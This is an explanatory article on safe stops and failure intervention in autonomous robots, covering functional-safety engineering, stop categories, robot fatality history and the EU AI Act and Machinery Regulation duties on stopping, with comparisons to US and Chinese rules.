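# Safe stops and failure intervention in autonomous robots: the engineering and the legal requirements

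## Faults, safe states and the parts of a safe stop

A safe stop brings a machine, after a detected failure or a command to stop, to a condition in which the remaining risk to people is acceptable. Autonomous robots need one because nobody is steering them when a part breaks, so either the robot or someone nearby has to intervene. The subject belongs mainly to functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with control systems whose failure could injure someone. Product-safety and workplace laws also oblige manufacturers and employers to keep such risks down. The robots range from factory arms behind fences to warehouse vehicles, walking machines, driverless cars and drones, and a stop that is harmless for one of these can be dangerous for another.

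### One failure, followed to standstill

A driverless warehouse vehicle with a total mass of 300 kg, travelling at a brisk walking pace of 1.5 m/s, has about 340 joules of kinetic energy, roughly what a 34 kg weight gains in falling one metre. A laser scanner at the front scans the floor ahead and sends a "clear" signal to a safety controller as long as it detects nobody within a set zone. The controller holds the brakes open with an electric current. When the current stops, springs close the brakes.

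Suppose the amplifier behind the scanner's light receiver burns out. This is a fault, a defect in a part or program. The scanner can no longer detect people, and this loss of function is a failure. Designers need both terms because a fault can exist in a machine for months before any function is lost, as when a cracked solder joint still conducts.

*Manipulating industrial robots* (ISO, 1992), the first international robot safety standard, defines a hazard as a situation that may give rise to injury or damage to health. A heavy vehicle moving among people it cannot detect is a hazard in this sense. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of an injury and its severity. The vehicle has lost the ability to stop when someone comes near, which is a safety function because its purpose is to prevent or reduce risk to people.

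Suppose the scanner tests its own receiver on every sweep and drops the "clear" signal when the test fails. The test and the controller's decision together take 0.1 s, during which the vehicle rolls 15 cm. The controller then cuts the current and the springs close the brakes. At a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², the vehicle takes another second and another 75 cm to stop, so it comes to rest 90 cm past the point where the scanner failed. (The times and the deceleration are illustrative, and real vehicles vary.) Standing still with the brakes closed is its safe state. Without the self-test, the same burnt-out amplifier could have left the "clear" signal on, and the vehicle would have kept driving at full speed, even toward a person in its path.

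The safe state also has to last, because people walk up to a stopped robot to find out what is wrong with it. *Industrial Robots and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning the reflector restored the signal, and the robot resumed its program and struck him. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths. Maintenance was under way in 24 of them, and in 32 the robot hit the victim while moving under its own power. Layne searched a federal register of fatal injuries by keyword, so the count depends on how officials described each death, but the share of maintenance cases is too large for wording to explain. Layne also recounts an earlier investigation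 involving a machine similar to the example vehicle, a laser-guided forklift that reactivated and crushed a worker who was pulling debris from it.

For this reason, the example vehicle's controller latches the stop, which means the vehicle stays stopped until a person has checked and reset it, even if the scanner recovers.

### Detection, evaluation and reaction

Engineers divide a safe stop into three parts. Detection is sensing a failure or a person, which the vehicle does with its scanner and the scanner's self-test. Evaluation is determining whether to stop, which the safety controller does. Reaction is changing the motion with the brakes, the drives, or the switches that cut their power. The parts work in series, so even a perfect scanner cannot make up for worn-out brakes.

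*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the parts and times of a real safe-stop chain. At Siemens, a small humanoid robot carried cubes between two workstations in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anyone who steps through, covered the open side. The stop command reached the robot by radio.

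| Link | Parts in the Siemens cell | Time each part takes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Light curtain; safety input module | 11 ms; 4–10 ms |
| Evaluation | Safety controller | 15–40 ms |
| Reaction | Radio message; reception on the robot; the halt itself | 30–39 ms; 5–20 ms; 0.3–1.0 s |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 s, assuming the radio message takes its usual 39 ms. The system tolerates up to 192 ms of silence before it treats the link as dead, and using that figure raises the total to nearly 1.3 s. With either figure, the mechanical halt takes most of the time, as it does on the warehouse vehicle, where braking lasts ten times as long as detection and evaluation together. Faster electronics would therefore shorten either system's stop only a little.

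The times don't measure how dependable each link is. In the Siemens cell, the detection and evaluation links consist of certified industrial parts, but the reaction link runs through the robot's own balancing program on an ordinary computer. Nobody has established that link's rate of dangerous failures, so Ding and colleagues claim no reliability rating for the whole chain.

### Protective stop and emergency stop

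A safeguard such as a scanner or light curtain triggers a protective stop automatically, as the blind scanner above did. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button or pulling a cord. Industrial robots must have both. According to the OPC Foundation, which publishes a common data format for industrial machines, the 2011 edition of the ISO robot standard requires at least one emergency stop function and, for protective stops, at least one function for connecting outside protective devices.

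In the Siemens cell, the light curtain provides the main protection and the emergency button only supplements it. The button depends on someone pressing it in time. If a person takes one second to notice the danger and reach the button, the example vehicle travels 1.5 m before braking begins. The person in danger may be unable to press anything, and bystanders may not know how to help. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, recounts the death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker whom a robot arm crushed in a Japanese plant in 1981. His colleagues were unfamiliar with the controls and did not know that opening the safety fence would have cut the power.

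The two stops also differ in what happens afterwards. Standards classify stops by when the power goes off. The robot manufacturer Universal Robots reserves the emergency stop for emergencies, and it removes drive power once the arm has come to rest. After a stop triggered by a scanner or light curtain, the company's robots stand still with the power on and may resume either automatically or after a manual reset. Automatic restart saves time, but it is defensible only where sensors continue to cover every place a person could be standing. The worker who cleaned the reflector was in a place that no working sensor covered.

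### Fail-safe and fail-operational designs

A fail-safe design stops operating without causing harm when it fails. OSHA's *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987) applied this idea to the sensors that detect people. A failure inside the sensor should either leave it unaffected or put it into a mode that cannot lead to an accident, which in some cases means switching the robot off. The usual method is to let the robot move only while it receives an actively maintained signal. The example vehicle stops whenever it loses its "clear" signal, so a cut cable or a dead power supply has the same effect as a person in the path.

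A radio link can follow the same rule if it has a watchdog, a timer that triggers a stop when no valid message arrives in time. Ding and colleagues tested their watchdog by switching off the radio access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging the network cable and halting the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 s. This shows that the mechanism works, but twelve trials are far too few to estimate how often it would fail over years of service.

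The 1992 standard set out the general rule under the heading "Failure to safety". If any single component fails in a foreseeable way, the safety functions must be unaffected or the robot must be left in a safe condition. The designer can therefore keep the function working, for instance with a second scanner, or stop the robot. The rule does not cover two components failing together. On a plain reading, it also does not cover a programming error shared by both channels of a duplicated controller, since no component has broken.

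Some robots, such as a drone in the air or a car in the fast lane of a motorway, have to keep flying or steering after a failure until they reach a place where they can stop safely. Engineers call a design fail-operational if it keeps the necessary functions running for a limited time after a failure. Such a design generally needs spare sensors, computers, actuators and power, which is a good reason to prefer a fail-safe design wherever the robot allows one.

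Cutting a robot's power does not always make it safe. OSHA warned in 1987 that cutting all power could drop a robot's arm or fling the workpiece, and recommended braking systems for emergencies instead. Ding and colleagues call a machine "fail-passive" if removing its power makes it safe. A warehouse vehicle held by spring brakes is fail-passive, and it stays safe without energy or computation. A walking humanoid falls over when it loses power. Its safe state is a balanced stand that its control program must maintain, so the program has to keep working through whatever failure caused the stop.

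### The 1979 death and the standards that followed

In January 1979, a robot killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old employee at a Ford plant in Michigan. Robots had worked in car plants since 1961. Judge Sullivan (1987) wrote in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* that Williams had gone into the third level of an automated storage area to investigate a malfunction when a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. Layne describes the machine as a robot arm and adds that it kept working and that nobody found Williams for another 30 minutes. Sullivan dates the death to 26 January, but the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* dates it to 25 January.

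A jury awarded the family $10 million against Litton, the manufacturer, which settled for less without admitting negligence. The family had claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. Litton blamed Ford, saying Ford had promised to train its workers and keep them out of the storage area unless the lock-out system was on. Levin (1989), writing for the Michigan Supreme Court in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, relied on indemnity law to reject Litton's attempt to recover the money from Ford, and did not decide who was at fault for the missing lock-out. On either side's account, though, part of the system had failed while the rest kept moving, and no working link connected a man's presence in the rack to the vehicle's brakes.

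A similar gap contributed to a death in July 1984. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, reports that a die-casting operator got past a safety rail, apparently to clear scrap metal, and the back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The entrance in the rail had an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when someone opens it, but he had not used the entrance, and no other sensor was operating. NIOSH recommended interlocked gates, with light curtains, motion sensors or floor sensors as a backup to stop the robot whenever a worker crossed the barrier.

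The first American robot safety standard, ANSI's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (R15.06, 1986), had 15 pages. The international standard, ISO 10218, followed in 1992. Fryman's *Robot Safety Standard to be Revised* reports that ISO used the 1999 American edition to update its standard, and the United States then based its own next edition on ISO's. That 2012 edition had 160 pages, according to ISHN's *ANSI/RIA R15.06-2012*. Both standards received new editions in 2025.

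Posch presents this history as a response to the deaths. The dates are consistent with that but do not prove it. The president of the robot industry's trade association told EHS Today that the association developed R15.06 in the early 1980s, so the work may well have begun before the 1984 accident.

### Law, standard and conformity assessment

A law is binding and usually states a result, for example that a machine must not endanger the people around it. A technical standard describes in detail how to achieve that result. Committees of experts write standards, and ISO, a federation of national standards bodies, publishes one only if at least 75 per cent of the members voting approve. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. In a conformity assessment, the manufacturer, sometimes with an outside body, checks the design and tests the machine against the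 requirements, and records the evidence.

DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, describes the European machinery law of the time. European law set basic safety requirements that no member state could vary. Manufacturers had to supply every robot system with a signed declaration of conformity and the CE mark, the visible sign of that declaration. Separate workplace safety rules applied to employers, and member states could make these stricter than the European minimum. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, a type of European technical standard, is legally presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. A manufacturer may choose another solution, but then has to show that it satisfies the law.

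The law requires the maker of the warehouse vehicle to produce an adequately safe machine, and a standard specifies how reliable the blind-scanner stop must be. The assessment must show that the stop as built is that reliable. Outside testers may supply part of the evidence. Universal Robots, for example, had the testing company TÜV Rheinland certify its stop functions to a stated performance level, a grade of reliability.

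The United States links law and standards more loosely. OSHA has no specific standards for the robotics industry, according to its *Robotics* page. It relies instead on general rules, such as those on locking out energy before maintenance. An OSHA presentation also lists citations for robot accidents under the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The voluntary standards still matter. As early as 1987, OSHA told its inspectors they could use one of them, R15.06, when evaluating a robot installation.

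## Finding out which legal duties apply

Two European laws require robots to stop safely. The AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence, mentions a stop button. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers most robots and has longer and more concrete rules on stopping. Until July 2026, a robot that relied on AI to protect people was due to come under both. An amending law known as the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), then stopped the AI Act's main duties from applying directly to machinery. Most robots are therefore bound by the stopping rules in the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Robot makers still need to know the AI Act, because it applies directly to some robots and because the European Commission must add requirements equivalent to the Act's to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

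The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation each have an Annex I and an Annex III, with unrelated contents. In the AI Act, Annex I lists product laws, and Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, such as in employment or border control. In the Machinery Regulation, Annex I lists machines that need special assessment, and Annex III contains the safety requirements.

### A stop button, fail-safe plans and risk management

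The AI Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems. Most fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Article 14* (European Commission, official online text), on human oversight, requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

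Reaching a safe state matters more than having a button. A program can halt while the robot it controls is still rolling, and halting the program that balances a humanoid makes the robot fall. The Act does not define a safe state, but neither result would qualify on any sensible reading. Providers must meet the duty "as appropriate and proportionate", and may either build the stop into the system or specify it as a measure for the deployer. The maker of the example warehouse vehicle could fit a button to the chassis or instruct the warehouse to install buttons along the aisles.

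The same article requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and override its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine reports, which can keep them from noticing that they need to press the stop button.

Automatic stops come under the European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which has weaker wording. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and technical and organisational measures must be taken to achieve this. Providers may use redundancy, meaning spare components or channels, and backup or fail-safe plans, but they don't have to. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 75*, a copy of the Act's explanatory note on robustness, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when certain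 anomalies occur or when the system leaves predetermined boundaries. The self-test that stops the example vehicle when its scanner goes blind fits that description, but a recital only helps to interpret an article and doesn't create a duty.

The AI Act requires a stop that a person can trigger and leaves the automatic stop optional, although safety engineers treat the automatic stop as the main protection and the manual one as a supplement. A provider who omits the automatic stop would have to show that other measures make the system resilient enough, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for resilience.

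The European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, requires the provider to identify the known and foreseeable risks, estimate them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and update the estimate with data from systems already in use. The provider must then reduce the risks by design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, and give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be acceptable. It is hard to see how a provider could judge the risk from a 300 kg vehicle moving among people to be acceptable without an automatic stop.

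Article 9 also requires tests before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has fixed in advance. Suppose the vehicle's maker replaces the laser scanner with a camera and a neural network trained to recognise people. Before running the tests, the maker would have to decide how often the network may miss a person, so that it could not loosen the limit afterwards to fit a disappointing result. But the provider chooses the threshold. Missing one person in a thousand might be tolerable if a scanner backed up the camera, and would be much harder to defend if the camera worked alone.

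### How the Omnibus moved machinery

These duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can qualify. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must be assessed by an outside body. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III. The law firm William Fry's briefing *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* lists the eight areas these uses fall into: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

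Annex I to the AI Act has two sections. For products in Section A, the AI Act's duties apply directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, which already included cars and aircraft, the requirements have to be set in the product law instead. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

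Since then, only a few provisions of the AI Act apply to a high-risk system in a machine: the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on testing in real-world conditions, and the final provisions in Articles 102 to 112. Articles 9, 14 and 15 are not among them, so Article 14 usually does not bind a robot maker directly.

The Commission must replace these duties by adopting delegated acts, which are detailed rules it issues under a power granted by the Parliament and the Council. These acts will add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Articles 9, 14 and 15, as well as its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Commission must also ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The terms "reflect" and "consistent"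 leave the Commission some choice over the wording, so nobody can yet work out the exact final duties from the old ones.

The acts must apply by 2 August 2028. The Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this period by another two. The Commission therefore has to adopt its text by early June 2028, or by early April if it allows for an extension. Adopting the text that late would leave manufacturers almost no time to redesign anything. In August 2026, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) reported that the Commission had launched a proposal.

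The list of articles to be reflected omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which matters for human intervention. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The Machinery Regulation is poorly suited to such duties because it mainly addresses manufacturers and sellers. In future, a manufacturer may have to supply a stop that a trained overseer can use, while only general workplace law obliges the warehouse operator to have such an overseer.

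### AI that brakes and AI that plans routes

The classification rule still applies to machines and will determine which AI systems the 2028 requirements cover. It depends on the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which the Omnibus narrowed. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

The original Act left "safety function" undefined. The Omnibus narrowed the term, so a component now fulfils a safety function only if the provider means it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A new paragraph also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under the next paragraph, however, any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, so the failure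 test remains almost as broad as before.

The warehouse vehicle's camera and neural network brake it when someone steps in front of it. They pass the purpose test because their purpose is to prevent injury. The European Commission's draft guidelines give almost the same example of a safety function, an AI system that triggers a safe stop in dangerous conditions. The network also passes the failure test, because the vehicle may hit a person the network fails to recognise.

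Now suppose a separate AI system plans the vehicle's route through the aisles to shorten delivery times. Its purpose is efficiency, so it does not pass the purpose test. Whether it passes the failure test depends on the rest of the vehicle. If the scanner and safety controller can stop the vehicle in time on any route, a bad plan only delays a delivery, and the planner is not a safety component.

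But if the planner can also set the speed, a malfunction could make it command 3 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s. With the same 0.1 s reaction time and 1.5 m/s² deceleration, the vehicle would then need 3.3 m to stop instead of 0.9 m, and a scanner zone sized for the lower speed would detect people too late. Because this planner endangers people when it malfunctions, it is a safety component regardless of the purpose its maker states.

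The Commission's draft guidelines treat household gas appliances the same way. AI that optimises combustion is a safety component if its malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, but AI that only schedules the heating is not. The guidelines also say that the danger must be more than a theoretical possibility. They date from May 2026, before the Omnibus became law, but this reasoning relies on the part of the definition that the Omnibus kept.

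Designers can make the vehicle safer by putting a speed limit in an independent safety controller that the planner cannot override. This also keeps the planner, which is complicated software, out of the safety case.

A safety component is high-risk only if the product must undergo outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires this for systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. That category is aimed at systems like the braking network, although the wording is unclear about whether it covers a network that no longer changes after training. It does not cover a route planner, because route planning is not a protective measure. On a plain reading, even the planner that can command a dangerous speed could be a safety component without being high-risk, unless the vehicle needs outside assessment for another reason. A vehicle with both systems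 is harder to classify, because the Regulation requires assessment only for the learned safety system.

The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act does. The component must serve a safety function, endanger people if it fails, and reach the market separately from the machine. The machine must also be able to run without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A braking network that the maker builds into its own vehicle is therefore a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, only the AI Act's definition counts in deciding whether a system is high-risk.

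### Control systems and stopping in the Machinery Regulation

A robot that counts as machinery must meet the safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that are relevant to its hazards, however its AI is classified. The Regulation excludes some robots, including military machines and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under their own laws.

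Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to prevent hazardous situations from arising. Faults in the hardware or logic, errors in the logic, and foreseeable human mistakes must not lead to hazardous situations. Control systems must also withstand foreseeable malicious attacks where the circumstances and risks warrant it. Section 1.2.1 goes further than the single-component rule of the 1992 ISO standard because it also makes the manufacturer responsible for programming errors.

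For the vehicle with the blind scanner, the most relevant rule is that protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command". A burnt-out amplifier that left the "clear" signal on would break it. Several related rules concern the stop itself:

- Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command.
- The machine must not start unexpectedly.
- No moving part, and nothing the machine is holding, may fall or fly off.
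- The loss of a wireless control link must not create a hazard.

The rule about falling parts makes cutting the power a doubtful choice for a robot arm that holds its load by motor force alone.

The section also covers machines that learn. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. A warehouse vehicle could therefore learn faster routes, but it could not learn to shrink its scanner zone to avoid delays. Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times.

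The section also requires two kinds of record. The first covers interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and must remain available for five years after each upload. The second applies to autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour. It covers the decisions of their software-based safety systems and must be kept for a year. Both are only for demonstrating conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

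Every control system has some chance of a dangerous fault, so no engineer could satisfy section 1.2.1 if it were read literally. Where the state of the art does not permit a manufacturer to meet an objective, the Regulation requires the machine to come as close to it as possible. The harmonised standards specify how close is close enough, expressed as a rate of dangerous failures.

Section 1.2.4 covers stopping, and its rules differ according to the purpose of the stop:

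| Kind of stop | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Normal stop | A control brings the machine safely to a complete stop and takes priority over the start controls. Power to the actuators must then go off. |
| Operational stop | Power may stay on where operation requires it, but the machine must monitor and maintain the standstill. |
| Emergency stop | A clearly visible and quickly accessible device stops the hazardous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks. It must work in every operating mode. |

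A robot arm that stops when someone interrupts a light curtain, but stays powered, is in an operational stop. Because electronics hold the arm still while the power is on, the machine has to monitor the standstill.

An emergency stop must stay in effect until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it may only permit a restart, not cause one. The Regulation also states explicitly that emergency stops are a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them, so a manufacturer cannot rely on one to make up for a poor scanner. Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt connected equipment that could be dangerous if it kept running, such as a conveyor that feeds the robot.

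Stopping a machine quickly can create new risks. A walking robot, for example, falls if the stop cuts its power. Under the Regulation, an emergency stop may trigger protective movements where necessary. A machine also needs no emergency stop device if one would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures the risk requires. A manufacturer who relies on this exception should expect to justify it in the risk assessment.

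Under section 1.2.3, a machine normally needs a deliberate command to restart after a stop, but in automatic mode it may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. The robot that struck a worker after he cleaned its sensor's reflector would not have met that condition. A later chapter of the annex adds a remote supervision function for autonomous mobile machines.

These requirements are much more specific than Article 14 of the AI Act. A robot maker who meets section 1.2.4 has probably done most of what Article 14(4)(e) would have required for physically stopping the robot. The AI Act goes further on whether the AI can be trusted, covering the quality of its training data, its declared accuracy and the overseer's understanding of its limits.

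### Dates for three robots

The dates depend on what kind of product the robot is and what its AI does. In the table, the AI in the warehouse robot and the surgical robot is assumed to be high-risk under Article 6(1). The third robot is assumed to be a warehouse vehicle with the same braking network, but its software also rates the performance of the people working around it.

| Date | Warehouse robot that brakes for people | Surgical robot with an AI safety component | Warehouse robot that also rates workers |
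|---|---|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | Machinery Directive of 2006 | Medical Devices Regulation | Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| From 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including sections 1.2.1 and 1.2.4 | Medical Devices Regulation, plus machinery requirements where these are more specific | Machinery Regulation, including sections 1.2.1 and 1.2.4 |
| From 2 December 2027 | No new duty | No new duty | AI Act, including Articles 9, 14 and 15, for the rating system |
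| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | AI Act, including Articles 9, 14 and 15, begins to apply | Same deadline as the first robot for the braking system |

The AI Act applies directly to the surgical robot because the Omnibus removed only machinery from Section A, which still covers medical devices. The robot's duties under the Act may still shrink a little. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws provide equivalent protection, and it can limit the overlapping AI Act duties to that extent.

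The third robot comes under the AI Act because employment is one of the Annex III areas, and the exemption for machinery covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). The Article 14 duty applies to the AI system that rates the workers, so the stop button has to halt the rating but need not halt the robot's movement. Critical infrastructure is also an Annex III area, so the duty would also apply to a robot whose AI operates safety valves in a public gas network. The result there would be different, because the safe state of the AI system is hard to separate from the safe state of the valves.

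The transitional rules can shift these dates by years. Under the AI Act, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the duties start may keep selling identical units without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A surgical robot launched in July 2028 could therefore stay outside Articles 9, 14 and 15 as long as its design did not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The Machinery Regulation is stricter because its cut-off applies to each individual machine. A vehicle first placed on the market on 21 January 2027 must meet the new rules even if the company has been building the same model since 2020.

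The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, still gives 2028 as the year the AI Act takes full effect. But the Omnibus has already postponed the high-risk duties once, partly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

### The trade unions' objection

Ståhl and Romani argue against the change on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift with an AI emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the AI fails to recognise him, and the driver only just stops in time. Nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, because there is no record. The AI Act would have imposed duties on data governance, cybersecurity and quality management, and in their view the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific rules. They object that these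 safeguards may now not arrive until August 2028, and that nobody knows how much of them will be kept after the transfer.

The Omnibus justifies the change by citing possible overlaps between the two laws, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online commentary, argues that the protection has been moved rather than dropped. The laws did overlap on stopping, but hardly at all on training data, which the Machinery Regulation does not regulate. Ståhl and Romani point out that the AI Act already had mechanisms to prevent duplicate work. The Omnibus's recitals describe three that let a company combine the AI Act's risk and quality procedures with those it already runs under other laws. Overlap was therefore a good argument for combining the paperwork but a weaker one for taking machinery out.

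The defenders can also point to the safety requirements that remain in force. A fault in the forklift's braking system that leads to a hazardous situation would breach section 1.2.1 whether or not the system uses AI. If the forklift counts as an autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record the safety system's decisions, so the complaint that no record would exist is too pessimistic for forklifts sold after January 2027. But only a national authority can request that record, so the driver and the safety representative would still have no right to see it. It is also doubtful that a driver-operated forklift with a fixed, pre-trained network counts as such a machine.

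As an interim measure until 2028, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. A machine that follows them is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. Ståhl and Romani object that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. Their objection is persuasive because, until the delegated act applies, Annex III contains no separate chapter on high-risk AI to which the presumption could apply. Following the standards early gives manufacturers some certainty, but careless manufacturers can ignore them.

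The gap is shorter than their article's phrase "two-year limbo" suggests. The AI Act's duties for AI in products had not yet started when the Omnibus passed. They were due on 2 August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028, including for Section A products. If the Commission keeps to its deadline, workers near machines will be protected a year later than under the original law, but at the same time as patients under surgical robots. The greater danger is that the delegated act will be late, because the duties for surgical robots begin automatically on 2 August 2028, whereas those for machines begin then only if the Commission has finished its work.

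Ståhl and Romani also warn that any further narrowing of "safety component" could take AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. The present definition doesn't raise that concern, because braking for people passes both tests. A future amendment that dropped the failure test would be more likely to exclude systems such as the speed-setting route planner than to exclude braking, because their makers can truthfully say the purpose is efficiency.

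### The United States and China

American law has no equivalent of the CE mark for industrial robots. A company can sell the warehouse vehicle without first declaring to any authority that it stops safely. The main public duty falls on the employer who uses it, under the general workplace rules that OSHA enforces. The detailed stopping requirements are in the voluntary standard R15.06, which becomes binding when a buyer writes it into a contract. Manufacturers can also be sued, as Litton was after the death of Robert Williams. European authorities can have a non-compliant vehicle withdrawn from sale before it hurts anyone, whereas American workplace inspectors deal with the employer, often after an accident.

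China relies on national standards, some mandatory and others only recommended. Its 2011 safety standard for industrial robots, GB 11291.1, adopted the text of an earlier edition of ISO 10218, including the requirement for an emergency stop and a protective stop. The standard fits humanoids poorly because it was written for industrial arms that stay put when they lose power. In early 2026, a standards committee under the industry ministry published a framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body. Safety and ethics make up one of its six parts. Such a framework sets out the standards that committees should write but does not itself impose a test on any robot. The individual standards written under the safety and ethics part therefore determine whether a Chinese humanoid must have a physical stop button and whether it must stay upright after someone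 presses it.

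## Choosing the safe state and the kind of stop

European law requires a robot to reach a safe state without creating new hazards, but it leaves the choice of that state to the designer. The choice is easy for the warehouse vehicle, which is safe standing still almost anywhere. It is harder for an arm holding something or someone, because the same position can be harmless at one moment of the task and dangerous seconds later. The designer has to choose a safe state for each phase of the task, and then a kind of stop that reaches it.

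### From hazards to safe states, phase by phase

MammoBot, a research prototype from the University of York, has two robot arms that support a patient too weak to hold the posture for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot give this support because of the radiation. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) divided the session into eight phases, from the start-up checks to the release of the patient, then searched it for hazards with two methods. With SHARD, analysts use guide words to consider what happens if the robot omits an action, performs it without a trigger, performs it early or late, or gets a value such as the force wrong. With STPA, they examine commands, including those that people give, and identify when each would be unsafe.

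Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing and from people misreading the robot's state, even though no part had broken. For example, the robot should let go of the patient at the end of the session, but letting go a few seconds earlier is dangerous because nobody else has taken the patient's weight yet.

To turn such a list into safe states, an engineer can ask what would happen in each phase if the robot froze, went limp or carried on. Before MammoBot's arms touch the patient, freezing is harmless. While they are moving the patient into position, they have to stop moving but keep supporting the patient. During the exposure, the arms hold still with nobody at the patient's side, so the support must last until staff can get there. After the last image, the arms become compliant (they yield to a light push) for the few seconds until staff take over, which is safe only because staff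 are close by.

MammoBot has two kinds of stop. The patient or the radiographer can halt the motion by saying "stop" or using a control, while the system keeps monitoring itself. A separate hardware emergency stop disables the motors. When a patient is leaning on the arms, the emergency stop is safe only if brakes lock the joints or somebody is already holding the patient.

### Stop categories and drive functions

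IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. IEC 61800-5-2 defines safety functions for drives, the electronics that power a motor. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*, a manufacturer's reference page, matches the stop categories to these functions as follows.

| Category | What happens | Drive function | Main advantage | Main weakness |
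|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Safe torque off (STO) | Needs the least working equipment | Motors coast and loads can fall unless brakes act |
| 1 | The drive brakes the motor, then power goes off | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Controlled motion, and no power at the end | Braking depends on a working drive |
| 2 | The drive brakes the motor and power stays on | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | Keeps the exact position | Standing still depends on power and monitoring |

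Safe torque off (STO) prevents the drive from supplying any power that could turn the motor, but it doesn't brake. If only rolling friction slowed the warehouse vehicle, at perhaps 0.2 m/s², it would coast for 5.6 m, compared with 0.75 m under its spring brakes. STO is attractive because it is simple. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a report from the German accident insurers' research institute, explains that nearly all the other functions need processors to calculate speeds and positions. STO can work by blocking the electrical pulses that make the motor turn.

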